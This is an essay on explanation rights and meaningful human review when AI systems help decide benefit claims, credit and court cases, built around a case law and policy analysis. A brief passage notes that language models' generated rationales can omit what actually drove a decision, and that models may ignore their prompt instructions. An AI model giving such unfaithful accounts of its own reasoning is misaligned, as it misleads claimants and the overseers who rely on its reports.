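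A person challenging an AI decision must be told enough to check each way it could have gone wrong. The agency may have got a fact wrong, so she needs to know which facts it used. It may have applied the wrong rule, so she needs to know which rule it applied. The facts and the rule may both be right but not support the conclusion, so she needs to know how the agency got from them to its conclusion. She also needs to know what would have changed the result, so that she can decide which evidence is worth collecting. Finally, she needs to know where to object and by when.

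Suppose that a fraud-detection program picked out her file because she had changed her phone number twice. A language model then decided the claim, and what tipped the result was a neighbour's note calling the man her boyfriend. Her three paragraphs compare with the list like this:

| What she needs to know | What the paragraphs contain | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The facts used | The shared address and the joint electricity bill | The neighbour's note |
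| The rule applied | The legal test for a couple, correctly stated | Who has to prove that the test is met |
| How the facts meet the rule | A statement that the two live together as partners | Why the man is a partner and not a lodger |
| What would have changed the result | Nothing | That her benefit would have continued without the note |
| Where to object | Nothing | The tribunal, the deadline and who will reconsider the claim |

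She would notice the last gap and could ring the agency about it, but she has no way to notice the first.

It is less clear that she needs to know about the phone numbers. They brought her file to the agency's attention but had no bearing on whether she has a partner. The agency could reasonably keep such triggers secret, because people who knew them could avoid being checked. But if the trigger had been a foreign surname, she would have grounds to complain of discrimination even if the agency was right about the man.

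A statement of what would have changed a decision can be true but useless to the person challenging it. If a woman lost her benefit because a man lived with her, it doesn't help her to hear that she would have kept it had he lived elsewhere. It would help her to know that the agency would have accepted a tenancy agreement and proof of rent.

### The step from evidence to finding

The third item on the list is especially easy to miss when the stated reasons are fluent. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that institutions should have to justify both the step from data to a claim about a person and the step from that claim to a decision about her. Its main example is an employer whose AI system predicts how long applicants will stay in a job. The employer takes a short predicted stay as a sign of poor diligence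 and rejects the applicant. The prediction may be accurate, but people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers, so the system never measured diligence.

They also show why greater accuracy doesn't always close the gap, and their argument fits the housing case well. Let *o* stand for what the agency can observe, here the address and the bill, and *z* for what it wants to know, which is whether the two are a couple. Any theory about how the two are related has the form:

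p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Here p(o) is how often such records occur, and q(z | o) is the assumed probability that people with such records are a couple. One official might assume that nine in ten such pairs are couples, and another that one in ten are. Both assumptions fit the agency's records perfectly, because the records contain only *o*. Collecting more electricity bills won't show which official is right. The agency needs a different kind of evidence, such as interviews with a sample of these households, or a good argument for its assumption. The claimant has to challenge that assumption, but her letter doesn't mention it.

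Mukundan and colleagues add that a person should be able to get a review without having to prove a hidden trait, which seems right here, since nobody can prove that she isn't in love with her lodger. They want institutions to write a "Validity Case" that states the claim, the evidence for it and the uses it supports. If the evidence failed, the institution would have to narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions it affected. The full document would best suit regulators and independent reviewers, and a claimant would need at most a page of it.

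### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The leading European ruling on what people must be told arose from a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused the contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing too low. CK asked for an explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

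The company cited trade secrets and disclosed little. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain, and a federal court agreed, but the company still provided nothing further. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court because the order had not been enforced. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) exactly what the company had to disclose.

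On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets CK understand which of her personal data it used and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, explains the court's reasoning. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision, give their point of view and ask for a person to intervene. They can't do this effectively without an explanation, so the court read the right to information as a right to an explanation.

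Handing over the algorithm would not satisfy this duty. If CK received a formula that multiplied forty variables by forty weights, she would still have to find out what each variable meant, which values the company had recorded for her, and what score the operator required. The court also rejected a detailed description of every step in the process, because an explanation has to be concise and intelligible, and CK could follow such a description no better than the formula.

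The judgment firmly supports the claimant's right to know which facts an automated system used and how, but only suggests that she should learn what would have changed the result. The CJEU press release says it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* presents this as something the company must disclose.

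A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not bar access automatically whenever a trade secret is at stake. This is a reasonable compromise, because somebody independent sees the material. But CK might still learn very little, and the official or judge who inspects the system on her behalf has to understand it.

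The GDPR right is also narrow because it applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, conclude that in court it would cover only "robot judges", whereas nearly all the tools courts use assist a human judge. The limit may be less strict for agencies. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the CJEU treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, an agency whose officials release almost everything the system writes might owe the housing claimant an explanation even though a person signed her letter.

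### Whether a generated rationale would be enough

Suppose the agency responds to the claimant's request by asking the language model why her benefit was stopped, and forwards the reply. If a scoring program made the decision and the language model wrote the explanation afterwards, the explanation describes principles that were not used to decide her case. It would be hard to read the court's word "actually" as allowing such an explanation.

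If the language model made the decision itself, its explanation might be accurate, but faithfulness tests show that these explanations often omit something that changed the answer. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy organisation, raises the same problem under US law. Judges there must set aside "arbitrary and capricious" agency action, and they can't easily assess whether a decision was reasonable if the model may have used a different reason from the one it gave.

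The CJEU did not ask for a record of every internal calculation, though. A printout of a model's billions of settings would fail for the same reason as a formula. An agency could meet much of the duty from its own records, without trusting the model's account. It knows which documents, legal test and instructions it put in the prompt, and whether an official changed the draft. It can also rerun the claim without the neighbour's note to see whether the result changes. If the model's rationale is consistent with these checks, the agency could use it as a readable summary.

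The "principles" are harder to state. In a credit score, they are the factors and how much each one counts. But nobody decided how much a joint electricity bill should count in a language model's judgment, and the model may not have followed the instructions in its prompt. An agency might have to admit that it can show which facts affected the result but can't state the principle that connected them to it. It isn't clear that a court would accept this as an explanation.

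Software can check some features of a generated rationale. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a tool that encodes public-sector cases in a formal vocabulary and checks the explanation for a decision against the relevant law. It tests whether the explanation is legally admissible, not whether the decision is correct. Such a tool could catch a letter that cited the wrong legal test for whether two people are a couple. It would presumably pass the claimant's letter, because a shared address is lawful to cite.

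### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, fills part of the gap that the GDPR leaves. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, even if a person makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for public benefits and helping judges research and apply the law. The organisation that used the system must answer her itself rather than send her to the company that built it.

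The housing claimant can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. An explanation of the system's role would help her because the agency would have to reveal whether the system found material, drafted the letter or decided the claim. "Main elements" is vaguer than the CJEU's phrase, so an agency could argue that the address, the bill and the legal test are the main elements, and that she already has them. Metikoš and van Domselaar point to a recital, part of the Act's introductory text, under which the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. That favours a stricter reading, since a letter that omits the neighbour's note gives her a poor basis for an appeal.

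The Act also exempts some systems that perform only minor tasks, such as improving work a person has already completed. If officials decide claims and use a model only to write up their reasons, the agency might argue that its system isn't high-risk and that Article 86 doesn't apply. Such a model has no access to an official's actual grounds unless she types them in, so its explanation could easily be wrong.

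It is unclear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. An amendment had entered into force on 27 July, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to it, lists eleven changes, none of them to Article 86. But the amendment postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, those rules will apply to uses such as public services and the administration of justice only from 2 December 2027. A claimant who writes to an agency now can argue that Article 86 is in force, and the agency can reply that no system is yet high-risk. The agency probably has the better argument, so the right may do little for anyone before December 2027.

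The postponed chapter also contains the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them. Until that duty applies, claimants may not know there is a system to ask about. Canadian applicants already face a similar problem, because they must prove facts that usually only the tribunal knows. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* explains that anyone who accuses a tribunal of handing its decision to an AI system has to show how the tribunal used the system and how much it influenced the decision.

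### A secret score in Wisconsin and another in Houston

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 86, so people who want to find out how a system works usually rely on the Constitution's guarantee of due process. That guarantee is fairly demanding for welfare payments. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that an agency must give a recipient its reasons and a hearing before stopping payments. Courts have been less consistent about secret scores.

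Prosecutors in *State v. Loomis* (2016) linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing a traffic officer. Before sentencing, the court received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, which rated him high risk on every scale. The judge mentioned this rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the rating's accuracy because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret.

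The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and criminal records used to calculate the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required any report containing a score to include written warnings for judges that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors, that the scores describe groups of offenders, and that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population. The report must also warn that some studies suggest the program may rate minority offenders too harshly, and that its makers didn't design it for sentencing.

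The warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they gave Loomis nothing he could use to challenge his score. He knew the facts but could not find out how the program had combined them or what would have lowered his score. If it had counted an old arrest twice as heavily as it should have, checking the arrest record would not have revealed the mistake. The court may also have gained very little from the secrecy. Metikoš and van Domselaar cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models anyone can inspect can predict reoffending as accurately as opaque ones.

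Teachers in Houston did better in court a year later. Their school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS treated the method as a trade secret, and the district didn't check the scores itself. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. The program calculated the scores together, so correcting one teacher's score would have meant rerunning the whole analysis and could have changed everyone else's.

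The judge allowed the teachers' procedural due-process claim to go to trial and rejected their other constitutional claims. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify. The case therefore ended without a final ruling, and the judge's decision does not bind other courts because it came from a trial court, whereas *Loomis* is the law in Wisconsin.

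The two cases can be partly reconciled, because the Wisconsin judge had other reasons for the sentence, while a Houston teacher could lose her job over a low score alone. But the courts also disagreed about what checking a score involves. The Wisconsin court thought checking the inputs was enough, while the Houston court thought the teachers needed to be able to check the calculation too. The Houston approach is better. In the housing claim, too, most serious mistakes would lie between the inputs and the result, since the address and the bill are both accurate.

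The Houston judge also dealt with trade secrets more bluntly than the CJEU later did. He thought that if an agency's secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the court should strike down the agency's policy and let the company keep its secret. This remedy suits public bodies well because they choose their suppliers and can require disclosure in the contract.

### Officials who could not explain the accusation

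In *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, the Oxford law professor Ignacio Cofone describes how the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm for most of the 2010s to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. The civil servants who reviewed the flagged claims were not told why the system had assigned the scores, so they knew no more about them than the accused families did. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

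One parent, Roger Derikx, told EUobserver's *Computer says No* that the authorities had ordered him to repay €68,000 and never explained why. They took his car and, for years, 40% of his salary. When parents asked for their files in 2019, many received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

Cofone argues that courts and agencies must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI, though AI sometimes makes this harder. The Dutch case strongly supports this. An official who knows only that a family's score is high can't tell them why, however willing she is to explain. A right to an explanation won't help the family if nobody at the agency has that information, so the agency has to make sure its own staff can explain a score before anyone acts on it.

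The algorithm was only part of the problem. A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. According to BTW Media, it also blamed rigid legislation and a harsh administrative approach, and found that parents had no real chance. Officials often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small error or a missing payment. A parent who knew exactly which payment was missing would still have faced ruin. Explanations help people enforce the law against an agency, but they help much less when the agency or the courts read the law too harshly.

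BTW Media also suggests that the state keep records that let officials reconstruct each case, including the data used, why the system selected the case, what the caseworker did and what she inferred from missing evidence. The Dutch government instead began with a public register of algorithms. By October 2024, the national audit office had found 120 AI systems in regular use and 167 in trials, and only 5% were in the register, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). Even with a complete register, a parent would learn only that a system exists, not how it assessed her claim.

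### Explanations in court

Metikoš and van Domselaar ask what a right to an explanation should involve when a judge uses AI. Like the CJEU, they think the right exists so that people can contest decisions. They divide the problem into three choices: whether explanations should be general or specific, whether they must be faithful or merely plausible, and whether courts should give up some accuracy for a system that people can understand.

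Two systems illustrate the choice between general and specific explanations. ADELE, a pilot for Italian and Bulgarian judges, predicts the outcome of cases but can give users only a general description of how it works. INACIA, a Brazilian system, uses a language model to sort cases by whether they have a basis in law, and gives reasons for each one. INACIA's explanations look far more useful to a losing party. But they are apparent reasoning, and a specific explanation that doesn't reflect how the system reached its result could do more harm than a general one, because the party might base an entire appeal on it.

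How demanding the right should be depends on why contesting a decision matters. If it matters because it corrects errors, a court can weigh its benefits against its burdens. Ronald Dworkin held that a person is entitled to win if the law is on her side, even if society is worse off, so a court can't excuse a wrong result because it saved money. Other theories value the chance to contest a decision as a form of respect, even when it doesn't change the outcome. Metikoš and van Domselaar tentatively favour a relational theory, which treats litigants as social beings and not only as rational individuals, because it directs attention to whether the right works in practice.

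Metikoš and van Domselaar cite proposals to require courts to use simple models whose workings people can read directly. They note that such a rule might ban language models from legal proceedings altogether. The rule would be excessive for tools that translate documents or sort files, but it is easier to defend for a score that could help send someone to prison, especially if a simple model would predict just as well.

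### Whether disclosure is worth the cost

Many officials would object that all this adds work and rarely changes a result. In an article on American administrative law, Caputo (2026) argues that requirements for records, reasons and transparency have preserved legality but have also piled up, making government both less comprehensible and less effective. Metikoš and van Domselaar set out the economic version of the objection. Richard Posner argued in 1973 that legal procedures should minimise the sum of two costs, the harm done by wrong decisions and the expense of the procedure itself. A duty to explain is then worthwhile only if:

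reduction in the cost of errors > cost of producing explanations and handling the challenges that follow

Whether explaining refusals is worth the cost depends heavily on the kind of explanation. Suppose an agency refuses 9,500 claims a year, half of them wrongly, and each wrong refusal does €5,000 of harm. At €20 per explanation, explaining every refusal costs €190,000, which is recovered if 38 more people, under 1% of those wrongly refused, get their decisions reversed. If the agency also reran each refused claim, leaving out one piece of evidence at a time, and had someone check the results, each explanation might cost €200. Then 380 more people, or 8% of those wrongly refused, would have to succeed, before counting the cost of appeals by people who had no case.

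The claim that explanations rarely help has some support. Many people don't appeal, no matter what they are told. CK's case also shows that a right may be of little use against a company that resists. In a dispute over a €10 phone contract, she had an order in her favour and still had to go to a second set of courts.

But the number of successful appeals understates the benefit, because an agency that uses one system for everyone repeats the same mistake. If one claimant discovers that the system treats every joint bill as proof of a relationship, the agency can reopen thousands of claims. Metikoš and van Domselaar likewise think that large-scale use makes it more important that people can challenge decisions effectively.

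The objection is therefore a weak argument against a short standard notice, though it is a good one against giving everyone everything. An agency can easily attach to every refusal a list of the documents the system received, the rule and burden of proof it was told to apply, the system's role in the decision, the evidence that would have helped and the address for appeals. The agency already has most of this on file, though it may have to withhold the name of the neighbour who wrote the note. It can rerun the system only for people who dispute the result, and leave disputes about trade secrets to the tribunal. If the agency can't reconstruct how it reached a refusal, the tribunal should treat the finding as unproven and restore the payments, which would also give the agency a reason to keep better records.

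## What human review must include to count

An agency that uses AI can answer many of the housing claimant's objections by pointing to the official who signed her letter, but the signature proves little if the official merely released the machine's decision. *Meaningful human review* is review by a person with the information, time, competence and power to reach a different result. European and British law both rely on some version of this idea, but neither specifies how much checking is enough.

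### When the law treats a signed decision as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that are authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need such a law.

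Under the European data protection authorities' 2018 *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. An agency therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having an official click once on each draft, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

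The CJEU went further in *SCHUFA* (2023), which treats a credit score as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and received only a general outline. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court rejected this argument because the bank couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty to. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

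A formal power to depart from a system's output therefore isn't enough. If the housing agency's officials release 99 in every 100 drafts unchanged, those drafts may already be decisions in law. But the court didn't say how strong the reliance on a system's output must be, and careful officials would also release nearly every draft if nearly every draft were right. To distinguish careful officials from those who approve drafts without checking them, a court would have to know what the officials do when a draft is wrong.

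The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though it lets a minister specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The phrase "in the taking of the decision" seems to exclude review by an official who first looks at the case after the claimant complains.

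The Act also makes automation easier. An organisation no longer has to fit a decision into one of the three exceptions unless the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. It must instead tell the person about the decision and let her respond, contest it and have a human intervene. An agency whose officials only sign drafts could therefore often act lawfully in Britain by admitting that its decisions are automated and providing these safeguards.

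### The proposed change to Article 22

The EU is also revising Article 22, through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change the article from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a statement of when such decisions are allowed. The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, resisted. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the change.

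The Council's draft negotiating mandate of June 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, again describes Article 22 as a right. It keeps one clarification from the Commission, that under the exception for contracts a company would not have to show that only a machine could make the decision. The fact that a person could also make it "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing". If several automated methods would work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one.

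The Council announced its final position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), and it may have changed the June wording by then. White's summary in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers personal data, AI training and cookies but doesn't mention Article 22. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament also has a position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (MLex, 2026) reports that a draft from two parliamentary committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text.

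If the June wording survives, little will change for the housing claimant. The clarification is about contracts, so it could affect someone like CK, who wanted a phone contract, but not the claimant, whose benefit depends on a statute. The recital explaining it doesn't define human involvement either, so *SCHUFA* remains the main guide to whether a signature counts as human involvement. Some businesses had hoped for a bigger change. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a lobbying letter from April, criticizes the Council's second draft as practically the same as the existing article.

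### The duty to make oversight possible

While Article 22 concerns whether a person took part in a decision, Article 14 of the AI Act regulates the system that person oversees. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 also requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

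These duties start only on 2 December 2027, as do the Act's other rules for high-risk uses such as benefit decisions (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it adequately. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. When an automated aid failed to report an event that the instruments still showed, students with the aid missed it about 41% of the time, while students working without the aid missed it about 3% of the time.

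Telling reviewers about this tendency is unlikely to do much to prevent it. An agency could probably satisfy a lenient reading of Article 14 with a training course, a warning on the screen and a button marked "reject". Article 14 requires that the official be able to reject a bad draft, but meeting that requirement does not show that she does so.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2022) makes the best-known argument that such rules do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies from several countries. Some banned or restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and some required human input to be "meaningful". Green argues as follows:

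1. Oversight policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably.
3. So these policies don't protect the public from faulty algorithms.
4. They do make such algorithms look acceptable, and they move the blame for mistakes from the agency and the developer to front-line staff.

Experiments on public opinion give the last step some support. Participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study thought a procedure was about as fair when the official usually relied on the computer as when she did all the work herself. The warnings that the Wisconsin Supreme Court required after *Loomis* are a reasonable example of Green's concern. The court wanted judges to be careful with a secret score, but it did not require anyone to show that the warnings helped judges use the score better.

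Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review both through a democratic process. This demand is sensible for a system that will decide thousands of claims, but would be excessive for a tool that sorts mail.

The second step is weaker as a general claim. A reviewer who misses most errors can still be useful if she catches some and introduces few new ones. Whether she does depends on the task, the tool and the working conditions, so it has to be measured.

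### Judges with risk scores

Many American judges receive a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing, so researchers have studied this kind of oversight in real courts for years. Kentucky made such scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. The changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial both increased a little, and the scores had no clear effect on racial disparities.

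Later studies have mostly had similar findings. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole and conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most. They describe the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, in which judges received recommendations from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and not in others. Judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time. The rates at which they wrongly released or wrongly restricted people did not differ significantly between the two groups of cases.

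Judges would not have done better by following the tool more often. When Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the tool with judges working alone, the tool made more mistakes and was unnecessarily harsh in recommending cash bail. A better tool might help more. In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Those figures assume that the court follows the model, and no field study has found gains of that size when judges are free to depart from it.

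The evidence on judges who do depart from an algorithm's advice is less reassuring. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges who could override an algorithm. Their 2023 working paper reports that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better and were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, a weak predictor of behavior on bail. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that departures from a sentencing tool's advice were linked to longer sentences for Black defendants.

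Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges show no sign of relying too much on algorithms, and that this should calm fears of automation bias. In Virginia, the tool's influence declined over time. They are probably right about bail scores. But 70% agreement doesn't by itself rule out over-reliance, because the judges may have followed the recommendation in exactly the cases where it was wrong.

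Their conclusion is also hard to extend to the housing letter, and their review deliberately leaves out systems that generate documents. A judge who receives a score still has to decide the case, and ignoring the score takes her no extra work. An official who receives a finished letter can approve it with one click, but to disagree she has to find the flaw and write a new letter. The draft also gives her reasons, and explanations make people rely more on an AI system's answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. The risk of automation bias therefore seems greater with drafts than with scores.

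### Checking default judgments in Los Angeles

A project at the Los Angeles Superior Court tries to reduce that risk by changing what the AI system gives the reviewer. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, in which the court rules without hearing the other side. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt-collection cases respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that court staff receive up to 30,000 default requests a year and have about four minutes for each. In that time they must check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages.

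The researchers first audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted to companies suing over debts they had bought. Three trained law students checked each case, and the majority view counted as correct. They found a defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late, in 4% of the cases. In 10% the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected first. Humans had reviewed all of these cases, and that review had clearly failed some defendants.

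The team then built an assistant around OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement it works in this order:

1. It searches the file for the relevant pages.
2. It extracts the quotations and tables that bear on the requirement.
3. A program looks for each extract in the original documents and discards any that it can't find.
4. The model uses the remaining extracts to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation.
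5. The reviewer sees the recommendation beside the quotations, can open the original page, and makes the decision.

For instance, the model might recommend finding that a claim is in time and quote the sentence on page 2 that gives the date of the last payment. If the date is on the page and the claim arrived within four years of it, the requirement is met, whatever led the model to its recommendation. The reviewer doesn't have to trust the model's account of its own reasoning, which largely avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations.

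To test the assistant, Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time spent on each requirement by 25.9%. The table shows the share of wrong decisions and the assistant's error rate when nobody reviewed its recommendations.

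| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 22% | 13% | 12% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Debtor's last known address | 15% | 11% | 8% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 12% | 8% | 7% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Sworn declaration | 3% | 2% | 1% |
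| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 10% | 7% | 9% |

On six of the seven requirements, students who used the assistant made fewer errors than unassisted students or the assistant alone. They caught most of its mistakes, though in a few cases they accepted a wrong recommendation where unassisted students were right. On the remaining requirement, human review made the assistant's results slightly worse. The students caught 17 of the 18 real mismatches but also rejected about 9% of the cases in which the amounts matched. The differences between the assistant alone and the assistant with a reviewer are small and could be due to chance. The evidence that assisted students did better than unassisted students is much stronger.

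GPT-4.1 is the same model that got every Wyoming case wrong in Posner and Saran's experiment, so the design probably explains much of the results. Earlier research cited by the team supports this. In an experiment with 206 law students, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) found that AI highlighting of the important passages in a legal complaint cut working time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting sends readers back to the document, which they may be tempted to skip when they have a summary.

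In the Los Angeles study's random sample of 92 default requests, six had defects that should have stopped them, and the court rejected none of the six. Students working without the AI assistant rejected such requests 73% of the time. The students had up to ten minutes instead of four, used a checklist that made them answer each question separately, and knew they were being tested. The numbers are very small, but they suggest that a court could improve its review a lot, even without AI, with more time and a better form.

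The results also call for caution because the participants were law students. Experienced court staff might use the assistant better, or trust it too much after months of good results. The team plans a year-long study inside the court. The study's website also marked unfinished requirements as satisfied, which may have favoured the faster, assisted group. And the task suits the method unusually well, because each requirement depends on something that should be in the file. A quotation can show the housing official that both names are on the electricity bill, but not that the man is a lodger if nobody has asked the claimant for the tenancy agreement.

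### When review makes decisions worse

The last row of the table is an example of a general problem. A reviewer can correct the machine's mistakes, but she can also overturn results that were right. For a decision with two possible outcomes, let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects a wrong one, and *f* the chance that she spoils a right one. Then:

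final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose an AI system gets 5% of its decisions wrong, and a human reviewer corrects 30% of those errors and wrongly changes only 2% of the correct decisions. In 10,000 cases, the system makes 500 errors. The reviewer corrects 150 of them but introduces 190 new ones among the 9,500 correct decisions, which leaves 540 errors. Review has raised the error rate from 5% to 5.4%.

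Review reduces errors only if she corrects more decisions than she spoils:

e × d > (1 − e) × f, or equivalently d ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e

If an AI system gets 5% of its decisions wrong, a human reviewer reduces errors overall only if she is more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. If she wrongly changes 2% of the correct decisions, she has to catch more than 38% of the errors. This becomes harder as the system improves. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, a reviewer who wrongly changes 2% of its correct decisions does net harm even if she catches every error.

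This is better read as an argument for choosing which decisions to review than as an argument for abolishing review. In the earlier example of 100,000 housing claims, a system with 95% accuracy rightly refuses 4,750 people, wrongly refuses another 4,750, and misses 250 undeclared partners. It makes 5,000 errors in all. The table shows how the same reviewer would change that total, assuming she is equally good at checking approvals and refusals.

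| Decisions reviewed | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| All 100,000 | 1,500 | 1,900 | 5,400 |
| The 9,500 refusals | 1,425 | 95 | 3,670 |

Reviewing only the refusals works far better because half of them are wrong, so most of the decisions she changes should be changed. It also takes less than a tenth of the work, and she could use the time saved to read each file properly, which should raise *d*. The agency would also have to check a sample of approvals to learn whether the system was missing more undeclared partners than the agency expected.

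The formula gives every error the same weight, but a woman who is wrongly refused may lose her home, which is worse than the agency losing some money on a wrong payment. An agency could reasonably accept a reviewer who raises the total number of errors if she prevents enough of the serious ones. A reviewer can also do things the formula doesn't count, such as listening to a claimant whose situation nobody foresaw, noticing that the system has started treating every joint bill as proof of a relationship, and answering for the result at a tribunal.

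However, making a reviewer responsible helps only if she has some control over the decision. Madeleine Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she could barely influence, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An official with five minutes per letter and a target to meet is in that position. Because she signed the letter, the claimant can blame her, which may protect the managers who set the target.

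### What a reviewer needs

The most obvious condition the evidence supports is enough time to check each case. In the Los Angeles audit, trained students needed an average of 14.1 minutes to check a case that court staff review in about four. Giving staff the same time for 30,000 cases would take roughly 5,000 more hours a year, about the work of three full-time employees. Nevada's plan would instead cut unemployment rulings to five minutes. Some of that saving may be real, since drafting takes a long time, but an agency should measure how long checking a draft takes before it sets a target.

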